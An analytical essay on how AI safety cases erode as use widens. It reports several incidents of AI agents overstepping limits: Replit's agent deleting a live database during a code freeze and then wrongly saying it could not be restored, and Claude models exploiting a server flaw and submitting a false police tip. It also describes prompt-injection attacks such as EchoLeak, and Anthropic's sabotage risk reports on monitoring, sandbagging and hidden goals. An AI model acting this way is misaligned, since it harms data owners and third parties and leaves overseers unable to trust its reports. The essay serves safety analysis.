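The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. Some exemptions from the filters are sensible, since a developer can't study how a model behaves without filters if they are always on. Anthropic had planned for this in October 2024, when it wrote that it would tailor safeguards to the "group of expected users". Before relaxing them for a partner, it would assess whether the partner was trustworthy and the use beneficial, and this vetting would act as a "compensating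 control".

The exemption was supposed to weaken the filters only for trusted people. On the feedback platforms, the flag weakened them for contractors whom the vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted. Anthropic's own teams used the same infrastructure, which is probably how an internal setting came to cover the contractors. Anthropic found that many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. In a footnote, it added that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. A job in red-teaming, where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix it, would have been enough to get access.

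Because the flag also stopped the logging, nobody was likely to notice misuse. Anthropic wrote that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The raw transcripts still existed, but somebody would have needed a reason to read them.

A judgement about one group of people had come to apply to a different and much larger group without anyone deciding that it should. The result was the same as with function creep, but this wasn't function creep in the strict sense, because the gap existed from the day the safeguards arrived and nobody widened the exemption in steps.

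### Why the February report missed it

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), dated February and the first under a new version of its safety policy, while the gap was still open. One section covers who could use Anthropic's models without the filters. It lists a large life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions and a US government product for people with security clearances. Other exemptions covered "a few hundred total users". Anthropic described manual vetting and said that since November 2025 it had granted exemptions at large organisations only to the individual employees who needed them.

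This list didn't include the contractors, although they outnumbered the life sciences company's exemptions by about five to one. It probably covered people for whom somebody had requested an exemption, and the contractors had theirs without a request. In August Anthropic explained more simply that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The February report concentrated on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic paid up to $45,000 for each new jailbreak that worked across many questions, and more than 100 outside hackers took part each month. This is a good way to test filters that are switched on, but the hackers could not discover that the filters were off somewhere else. The blogger Zvi (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if somebody got past the classifiers, there is a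 good chance they went around them entirely and didn't need a jailbreak.

After finding the gap, Anthropic changed its February assessment from "very low" to "low". This correction is easy to confuse with a separate change, because the August report also raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* covers only the misalignment rating. Zvi brings up the correction while discussing misalignment, and The Next Web doesn't name the category.

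The rating that moved from "very low" to "low" was the one for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Zvi places the correction in section 4.6.1 of the August report, and section 4 is about chemical and biological weapons. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known types "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel types "low", with substantial uncertainty, so only the rating for known types could have changed in this way. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also identifies it as the rating for non-novel weapons.

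The size of the correction is hard to judge, because Zvi doubts that anyone has a strict definition of "very low" and "low". But its direction matters for anyone who relied on the February report. The risk was already higher in February than the report's rating indicated, and the argument for that rating had left out 50,000 people.

### What the later review found

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the human users had typed during the eleven months for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

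They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

The review is fairly strong evidence about those 62 conversations, but weaker evidence about the red-teaming ones. According to Anthropic, a red-teaming job would have been enough to give an attacker access. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so an attacker's questions would have looked like ordinary work. If three of the 378 transcripts had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78% of the time. Even if the sample had included them, a careful reader might not have recognised them. The whole review also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed.

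Anthropic reached its conclusion partly because most of the conversations were short. In February it had argued that someone without expertise would probably need dozens of queries over weeks or months to build a biological weapon, though it said it wasn't confident about this. Zvi agrees that sustained help probably raises the risk more, but thinks a single conversation could also make a substantial difference, because it might solve the one problem a person is stuck on.

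In a trial described in the February report, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Every participant still made critical mistakes. This suggests that access was a real help but not enough by itself, at least for that model. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model by February.

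Anthropic said that finding the gap made it think other similar problems were more likely. Zvi thought this was the right thing to worry about, and was struck by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect.

In a second incident involving the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and used models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was available this way for about two weeks without the biological filters. The access had been open for several weeks when Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes and could check the logs afterwards.

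### Ordinary users and sensitive uses

Having many users can also invalidate a safety argument, even if none of them means any harm. People bring a general assistant all kinds of problems, including some that its developer hadn't prepared it for.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. In May, OpenAI reported that its tests had looked good and that users in small trials had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

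The company also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus. The change required no new permissions for ChatGPT. Too much praise for a cover letter is a small problem, but the same habit is dangerous when a user in a mental health crisis asks whether to stop taking medication. An argument that ChatGPT was safe as a writing aid wouldn't have covered that question, and the user would have had no reason to know that.

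In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. At the same rate, a trial with 500 users would have a 47% chance of including no such person in a given week. Its organizers could easily conclude that the assistant was safe without seeing how it responded to a suicidal person.

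Over that year, OpenAI introduced parental controls and break reminders, and consulted more than 170 mental health experts while training its models to recognise distress and point people towards help. It reported that responses falling short of the desired behaviour had dropped by 65 to 80%, which still leaves at least a fifth of them. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which brought the sensitive use into the safety argument after a great many people had already adopted it.

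This problem is hard to test for because it may appear only after a long conversation. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that short benchmarks can miss such behaviour. It cites research by Anthropic suggesting that a model can become more harmful after repeated prompts that push it towards self-reflection or emotionally sensitive exchanges. A developer that tests distressed messages one at a time wouldn't see that change.

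### Why developers still widen access

Expanding access can still be worthwhile. A system with a million users can help far more people than one with 500, and many of them have no good alternative. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a divorce at three in the morning may not be able to afford a therapist or see one at that hour. When harms are limited and reversible, it is reasonable to accept more incidents in exchange for much more benefit. That reasoning is harder to apply to biological weapons, because one successful attack could outweigh the benefits to all other users.

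A filter that blocks every question about viruses also blocks people working on vaccines. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes consulting experts and retraining a classifier to block far fewer harmless biology requests than at the model's launch, while still generally catching harmful ones and dual-use research. The Next Web notes that Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards on a public model in 2026. A filter that blocks fewer requests is looser in one sense, but if it is also more accurate, it can let more scientists work without helping an attacker much.

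Outsiders also find faults that a developer misses. Zvi read the August report as showing that the UK government's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. The tip about the stolen API key also came from outside.

Wide access can also include checks on who gets it. Up to 10,000 people at the life sciences company can use Claude without the biological filters, under a process that assesses the company's security and limits access to employees who need it. At the illustrative rate of one dangerous person in 100,000, a group of that size would still have about a 10% chance of including one before any vetting.

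## What fails when an agent gains permissions?

An outsider who gets an instruction to the office agent can make it do only what its permissions allow. When the agent could only draft payment entries and replies, an outsider could do very little through it. Each new permission increases the harm an outsider could cause, and the size of the increase depends on which permissions the agent already has.

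Permission to read data and permission to send messages don't settle which data an agent may send to whom. *Scan Before You Install* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in reusable skills for agents, describes an agent that had permission to read its conversation history and post messages in the workplace chat app Slack. An instruction planted in something it had read earlier told it to send information to a particular recipient. The agent had permission for both steps, but the user had never agreed to the transfer. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

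### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending the private data out.

Instructions planted in a web page can work because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the page's contents as one long sequence, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. Developers can make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but an attacker can phrase them in endless ways.

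Even without an email tool, an agent can pass data to whoever runs a website by loading an image from the site or showing the user a link to click. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such leaks quickly in their own products, but they can't protect a user who connects tools from several sources.

Suppose the office agent could only read messages from suppliers. A dishonest supplier might plant an instruction in one, but the worst result would be a misleading summary. If the agent could only read invoices, it would know what every supplier charges but couldn't tell anyone outside the company. If it could only send email, it might embarrass the company but couldn't reveal prices it had never seen. An agent with all three permissions can read a supplier's planted request for a competitor's invoices, look them up and email them to the supplier. This requires no stolen password, and in the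 log it looks like the agent's normal work of answering suppliers.

The office agent had two of the three ingredients from the start, because suppliers write the invoices. The original safety argument held because a person sent every reply. Letting the agent send email added the third ingredient, although the administrator who approved the change may have seen it as a way to save a few clicks.

This is easy to miss in a list of permissions. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) defines ten dangerous combinations of capabilities that software can check for when someone installs several skills. Some combinations need only two capabilities, such as reading files and communicating externally. The paper's version of Willison's combination leaves out untrusted content, because that depends on what reaches the agent in use and can't be determined from a skill's capabilities. The office agent's settings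 would likewise show that it may read invoices, but not that outsiders write them.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these things in any one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions.

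The rule is broader than Willison's warning, which covers only data theft, because it also includes the power to change things. If a planted instruction makes the office agent pay a false invoice, the company loses money even though no secret has leaked.

Meta works through an invented email assistant, and its suggestions carry over to the office agent quite well:

| What the company removes | How the agent would work | What the company loses |
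|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only messages and invoices from senders the company trusts | New suppliers get no answers |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It answers general questions without access to invoices, staff email or payments | It can't tell a supplier when an invoice will be paid |
| Sending and changing things | A person approves every message and payment | Staff lose much of the time they had saved |

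A company could keep all three properties and try to filter out the attacks, but attackers can adapt to the filters. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts suggest that newer models resist much better, but a good result against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

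Willison liked Meta's rule but soon objected that its diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, also replied that the rule counts any system that matters to the user's security as sensitive. An agent without access to sensitive systems could then change only things that don't matter, for example in an isolated test environment.

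The rule still holds under this reply, but someone has to decide which systems matter. The reply also covers only the agent's own user, while an agent on the open web can change things that belong to other people.

Another weakness is that the rule covers only a single session, which matters if the agent has a memory. *Scan Before You Install* describes a case in which material fetched while installing a skill became standing instructions for later sessions. The office agent could read supplier messages on Monday and handle confidential email on Tuesday without breaking the rule, and still follow instructions on Tuesday that a supplier had planted the day before.

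### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that summarises email and searches documents for office workers. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot could read any email or file that the employee using it could open. It couldn't send email, and only people with an account in the organisation could ask it questions.

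Outsiders could give Copilot instructions and receive information from it, although it was natural to assume they couldn't. Anyone can email an employee, and Copilot might read that email while looking for material to answer the employee's next question. The employee's software also loaded some web content automatically when it displayed Copilot's answer, which could carry private information to an outsider. The attack needed only one email and no clicks from the employee.

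Nobody had given Copilot permission to send data out, but it had the affordance, meaning it could do so in practice. A reviewer checking its permissions would have concluded that it couldn't. Its read permissions weren't much help either, because Copilot could read whatever the employee could. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the Aim researchers stressed that an "underprivileged email" shouldn't be able to relate to privileged data.

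Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. EchoLeak therefore shows that such an attack could work on a widely used product, but not how often attackers try. According to Windows Central, Aim's co-founder said that Copilot's default configuration had made most organisations more vulnerable. Many of those organisations had presumably never decided to let the same assistant read both outsiders' email and internal files.

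### Replit's deleted database

An agent can also do serious damage without an attacker. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-English requests. The agent could change the app's live database, which held real records. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission.

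Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

The agent could access a sensitive system and change it, and it went wrong without any untrusted input. Meta's Rule of Two allows this combination of permissions. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that changes live systems with as little human intervention as possible and is protected by filtering what it reads. Meta does say that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

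Lemkin's safety argument relied on an instruction that the agent could ignore. Replit's remedy is stronger because it keeps the agent from reaching the live database, so the agent can't delete it, however badly it misreads a request.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed that Claude models had interacted with real websites in ways the company hadn't intended. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, a model exploited a flaw in a university's server to get round an obstacle in a scientific analysis. In another, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

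These cases are easy to confuse with four earlier ones, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. The assumption that failed in those cases was that the test was offline. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it.

The October report also covers tests in which Anthropic deliberately enabled internet access. In one, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. The test relied on the assumption that a model with live access would do no harm on other people's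 websites if it followed these rules.

On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description. The tip was marked as spam, and investigators never received it.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. It thinks that in the case of the tip, the model was just producing example content for its task. If so, the model did roughly what it was asked to do in the test, and the list of forbidden actions was incomplete. The test also shows why Ayzenberg's definition of a sensitive system is too narrow, since the form mattered to the police and the victim's family even though Anthropic's own security didn't depend on it.

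Anthropic didn't find the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. According to Bot Mutiny, the police said that Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip late partly because of the order in which it searched. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests that were meant to be offline, and only later covered tests that were meant to have internet access. It was reasonable to start with the tests most likely to contain a serious break-in. But Anthropic had already admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, and that for most of them it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts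 afterwards.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. The new tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this result provides little evidence about what the tools would miss. The suspension also leaves Anthropic with fewer ways to find out how Claude behaves on the live web, where customers use it.

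Rijo notes that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of test runs affected. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access. It was testing the model's hacking skills with the usual cyber safeguards off, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

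### Remedies and what they cost

The oldest remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) adds a ban on certain combinations of permissions. In its example company, an agent that can read the database can't also email outsiders or make web requests, and if a task appears to need both, the software removes the external communication. This would stop the office agent from leaking a competitor's prices, but also from telling a supplier about the supplier's own invoice.

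Cutting back permissions that people already use takes a lot of work. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that reduced standing access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. A company that sets narrow permissions at the start should have much less work to do, but it has to know in advance what the agent will need.

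Expiring permissions address function creep more directly. If the office agent's access to staff email had lapsed after three months, somebody would have had to renew it, perhaps after the supplier form had opened. That person might have asked whether an agent that answers suppliers should read staff email at all. But useful work stops whenever a renewal is late, and busy administrators may renew everything without looking. Expiry wouldn't have helped Lemkin, because his agent was using its access to build the app when it deleted the data.

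Another approach is to separate reading from acting. Reddy and Gujral think keeping outsiders' email apart from internal documents could have blocked EchoLeak, though they accept that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) applies the idea to agents that work by looking at a screen. Its software hides everything on the screen by default and uncovers only the parts there is reason to trust.

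Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model sees the user's request and plans the steps, while another reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers that break the rules. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs such as handling email and making bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a guarantee that its security rules held. The same kind of agent without the protection completed 84%. That reduction seems acceptable for an agent with access to payments, though somebody still has to write the rules.

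Separation also doesn't make the untrusted material true. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that a harmful prompt injection must either send private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability the agent wasn't given. The office agent is a counterexample because it has permission to make payments. A fraudster who gets it to accept the wrong bank details can take the money without the agent leaking private data or exceeding its permissions.

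The remaining safeguard is to ask a person before the agent does something irreversible. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) suggests going further and requiring the user's confirmation before an agent that has just read untrusted material can open confidential files. That could mean asking for confirmation on nearly every supplier message, and approval fatigue would soon make the requests useless. The software also has to decide which actions are irreversible, and it can get this wrong, as Replit's agent did when it misjudged whether Lemkin could recover his data.

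A sensible compromise for the office agent would be to require confirmation before the first payment to any new bank account, however small. Such payments are rare enough that a finance clerk might still phone the supplier to check.

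## How did Anthropic's safety argument hold up as the use of Claude widened?

In October 2025 Anthropic published a safety argument for Claude. Unlike the email about the office agent, it listed the claims it depended on and, for each claim, an event that would undermine it. Later versions followed in February, April and August 2026. Over that time Claude became more capable and people used it more widely, so the four versions show what happens to a real safety argument when its context changes.

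### The pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first version of the safety argument as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. The argument covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might plant weaknesses in Anthropic's code for a future model to exploit. The argument excludes deliberate misuse by people.

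Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low but not negligible", based on three claims about the model. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. The evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable included basic mistakes, such as trying to receive payments at account numbers it had made up.

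Anthropic then examined nine pathways to catastrophe. Seven involve Claude's use within Anthropic, because Claude usually gets powerful affordances there first. The other two are sabotage within another AI developer and sabotage of decisions within a major government. Anthropic rated its reasons for reassurance about each pathway as weak, moderate or strong.

### The claims about context

Most of the claims in Anthropic's list concern the model or the tests, but four describe the deployment context:

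| Load-bearing claim | Example of an event that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model is doing | A new model works where one of the pathways clearly applies, and fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of its behaviour |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | The model does nearly all the important work in one area, and no expert routinely reviews it closely enough to catch serious problems |
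| No major government relies on Claude so heavily that it could sway high-stakes decisions | Credible reports that a government with access to Claude relies on any language model in this way |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information that one does, if Anthropic can't or doesn't stop it by enforcing its terms |

The number 25 reflects how much Anthropic depended on its employees to notice and report strange behaviour. It is a rough measure because it counts the people who can see the model's work, not how much of it they see. Twenty-five people can follow a hundred sessions a day quite well, but they would miss nearly all of a million.

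The event for the government claim is better designed because it covers any language model. Anthropic would have to reconsider the claim if officials began to rely on a competitor's product, which could give it some warning before the same thing happened with Claude.

The claim about other developers relied on Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing frontier models. Anthropic also expected competitors to use Claude mainly for testing or small-scale casual work. It acknowledged that customer privacy limited how well it could enforce the terms.

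Anthropic wrote that each of these events could undermine a claim in its argument unless further investigation settled the matter. This is sensible, since a news report may be wrong. But it means that the list only identifies when Anthropic should look again, and doesn't commit the company to narrowing Claude's use in the meantime.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, checked the argument before publication. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low and found the reasoning about governments and other developers sufficient. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After revisions on both sides, three significant and nine minor ones remained. The main one was that Opus 4 might follow simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read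 its reasoning would find nothing. METR also wanted Anthropic to say more clearly which pieces of evidence, if wrong, would change the conclusion.

### Better models weaken two supports at once

Opus 4's unreliability reduced the risk of sabotage in two ways. A model that makes obvious mistakes will probably bungle a complicated attempt, and people give such a model less to do. Anthropic noted that unreliability was part of its case for low risk but also had "a major negative impact on how widely we use Opus 4".

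A more reliable successor would therefore be better able to carry out sabotage and would have more opportunities to do so. Safety engineers worry about this kind of link because it makes two safeguards worth less than they seem. Suppose each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of losing both is 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if the same improvement in the model defeats both. These figures are illustrative, but Anthropic's argument has this structure wherever it relies on both the model's weakness and its limited use.

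The claim about governments has the same problem, since Anthropic expected them to be cautious partly because AI models had no public reputation for high reliability. Human review probably gets worse too. People who are used to finding mistakes will look for them, but the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

Reliability is still valuable because a reliable model causes fewer accidents, and accidents are much more common than sabotage. But a developer that improves its model and gives it more work can't keep citing the old model's unreliability in its safety argument.

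METR accepted most of this reasoning but disputed one inference. Anthropic had argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be incompetent, since people would then use it less. METR replied that the model might hide its abilities to wait for a better opportunity or to mislead researchers about how fast models were improving. If so, the limited use of a model that appears weak is less reassuring.

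METR also thought that Opus 4 might do hour-long software tasks reliably with an expensive scaffold, such as one that ran the model a thousand times and chose the most common answer. It considered this impractical and still well short of what sabotage would require. But reliability depends partly on the software around the model, so a company can lose some of this protection without changing the model.

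### February 2026: use without an operator

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 appeared shortly after the model's launch. By then Anthropic's staff were using it in research, training and security, "in settings both with and without human operators". The company knew less about outside use, but expected it to be substantial among the general public, major governments and large technology companies, including, in some cases, other frontier AI developers.

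That expectation comes close to the event that would have undermined one of the October claims. Substantial use "in some cases" may not amount to use at scale, so the claim had not necessarily failed. But the February list omits the claim, which a reader would notice only by comparing the two lists. Anthropic also lowered its rating for the limits on other developers' use from moderate to weak. It dropped its earlier prediction of testing and casual use, which leaves only the terms of service. Anthropic redacted a footnote in this part of the report, so the published reasoning may be incomplete.

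It was also harder to argue that the model lacked capability. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Most of the automated tests for independent AI research were now too easy for it, so Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 respondents thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic called this case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

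Because the arguments from limited use and limited ability had both weakened, Anthropic put more weight on its argument about the model's goals. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had also been widely used without warning signs.

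This kind of argument is better for a widely used model because, like DeepMind's inability argument, it doesn't depend on an administrator's settings. A model that isn't disposed to sabotage anyone is as safe in a ministry as in a research lab, at least in this respect.

The exception is what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment, in which a model takes up a dangerous goal only in certain situations. Anthropic said that its case against this was somewhat weaker and depended more on which scenarios it tested. Every new use of Claude adds situations, some of which will differ from anything it tested, so function creep is most likely to matter for the part of the argument about goals that is least certain.

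Monitoring could make up for this inside the company. An automated classifier checked at least a tenth of the prompts that most employees sent to Claude Code, and a person had to review code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases. Outside customers had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond the ordinary ways for users and researchers to report problems. Anthropic thought a customer would have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy sabotage, but it had not measured this.

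One footnote changed in a way that fits the new pattern of use. In October, Anthropic said that a new model could be used on a small scale before its assessment if any real-world powers it had came with "hands-on human oversight". In February, it asked instead for "meaningful oversight or monitoring", which automated monitoring could satisfy without a person being involved.

METR (2026) reviewed this version and again agreed with the conclusion, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its main objection concerned the tests of Claude's goals. Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognises a test, and METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, so there might be more that nobody had found.

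METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is weaker evidence against harm that is rare or hidden, as competent sabotage would be. This evidence also existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it can't have supported the decision to release. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed that version separately.

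### How much do governments rely on Claude?

Anthropic kept the government claim in February, even though it now expected major governments to use Opus 4.6 substantially. The two statements are compatible, because thousands of civil servants could use Claude to draft letters without giving it any influence over an important decision.

But the evidence for the claim had weakened. Anthropic lowered its rating for the limits on government use from strong to moderate, and its rating for monitoring from moderate to weak. It acknowledged that it could see little of how governments use Claude. This made it harder to test the model under realistic conditions, and so harder to find any backdoor an adversary had planted.

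Its main reason for optimism was that governments are slow to adopt new technology, "especially, legislatures and similar high-level decision-making bodies". This is plausible for a parliament but less convincing for an army or an intelligence agency, which may have urgent reasons to adopt a tool that saves time. The American military has used Claude, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over limits on that use.

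Limits on use wouldn't settle the question of sabotage, because they govern only what a customer may ask Claude to do. The safety argument depends on a claim about how much Claude could affect a decision against the customer's wishes, which depends on how officials treat its output. A military could respect every limit and still let Claude select which reports reach a commander.

Even with human approval, a model has a great deal of influence if officers accept nearly every target it recommends. To assess that influence, Anthropic would need to know how often officers disagree with the model and how much time they have to check its recommendations. A developer is unlikely to get those figures from a classified system.

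Anthropic also changed which harms the argument covers. The February version included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" in the threat, but the April version excluded honest mistakes. The narrower scope makes the argument about misalignment cleaner, but a government that relies on a model is also exposed to its mistakes. An official who reads only the April conclusion could wrongly assume that "very low" covers the risk of a wrong answer in a crisis.

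### April 2026: limited powers are no longer enough

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered significantly more capable than its predecessors. Employees used it extensively as an autonomous agent, though it had no permission to manage access controls. The model had the opportunity to carry out most of the actions in the pathways, so Anthropic concluded that it could not "rely solely on limited affordances to rule out any of the pathways".

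Anthropic thereby admitted that an old support for its argument was no longer sufficient, and it reorganised the argument accordingly. In the new version, Anthropic considers how likely Mythos Preview is to attempt sabotage and how likely monitoring and security are to stop it. To assess the first, Anthropic tested the model partly on data from real work inside the company. These tests are more realistic than invented scenarios and probably include genuine opportunities for sabotage.

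However, they cover only the work that employees were already doing. Anthropic identified a remaining risk from changes in internal use, for example if staff started to rely on a new scaffold that brought out behaviour nobody had seen before. This is function creep within the company, but the report doesn't set a point at which a new scaffold would require a new assessment.

The ratings show how the supports changed over the three versions:

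| Reason for reassurance | October 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to sabotage safety research through deliberately poor work | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Monitoring would catch a model copying itself to an outside server | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Safety research doesn't depend too heavily on Claude | Moderate | Weak | Moderate, on a new basis |
| Other AI developers make limited use of Claude | Moderate | Weak | Left out |
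| Governments make limited use of Claude | Strong | Moderate | Left out |

The only rating that recovered did so after Anthropic changed the reason for it. In October and February, Anthropic said that Claude didn't commonly do any critical part of the company's research without frequent human participation and review. In April it said that staff didn't trust Claude's work without checks, which included human review, validation of important results and automated searches for bugs. Unlike the earlier reason, this one can be true even if people mainly inspect the results rather than take part in the work.

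Checking results may be enough to find a bug, but it is less likely to reveal that a model has steered a project towards an unpromising idea. Anthropic estimated that selective poor work would be unlikely to make an experiment take more than four times as long, up from three times in its October estimate. It also expected checking to support the safety argument even less as models became more reliable and staff trusted them more, a connection it had already made in the pilot.

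Anthropic left external use out of the April argument because only a small set of customers had access to Mythos Preview. This was reasonable for that model at that time, but it made the argument depend on restricted access. That assumption would fail as soon as Anthropic put a comparable model on general release, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

The list of claims and undermining events was gone as well, replaced by one paragraph in which Anthropic said it would probably redo the analysis for new training runs that could change its assessment. That paragraph covers new models, but not what would happen if the company gave Mythos Preview more permissions or opened it to more customers.

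Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered the model its best-aligned so far, but the model's greater capability raised the risk. Mythos Preview sometimes got round technical obstacles by ignoring instructions, and in fewer than two completions per million it was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these errors were tolerable at this level of capability but not for much stronger models.

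### August 2026: external use comes back

By August Anthropic had put external use back into the argument. It claimed that catastrophic harm from external use was unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company, and that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent it. It described safeguards as "likely" to prevent reversible threats inside the company, except for deliberately poor research.

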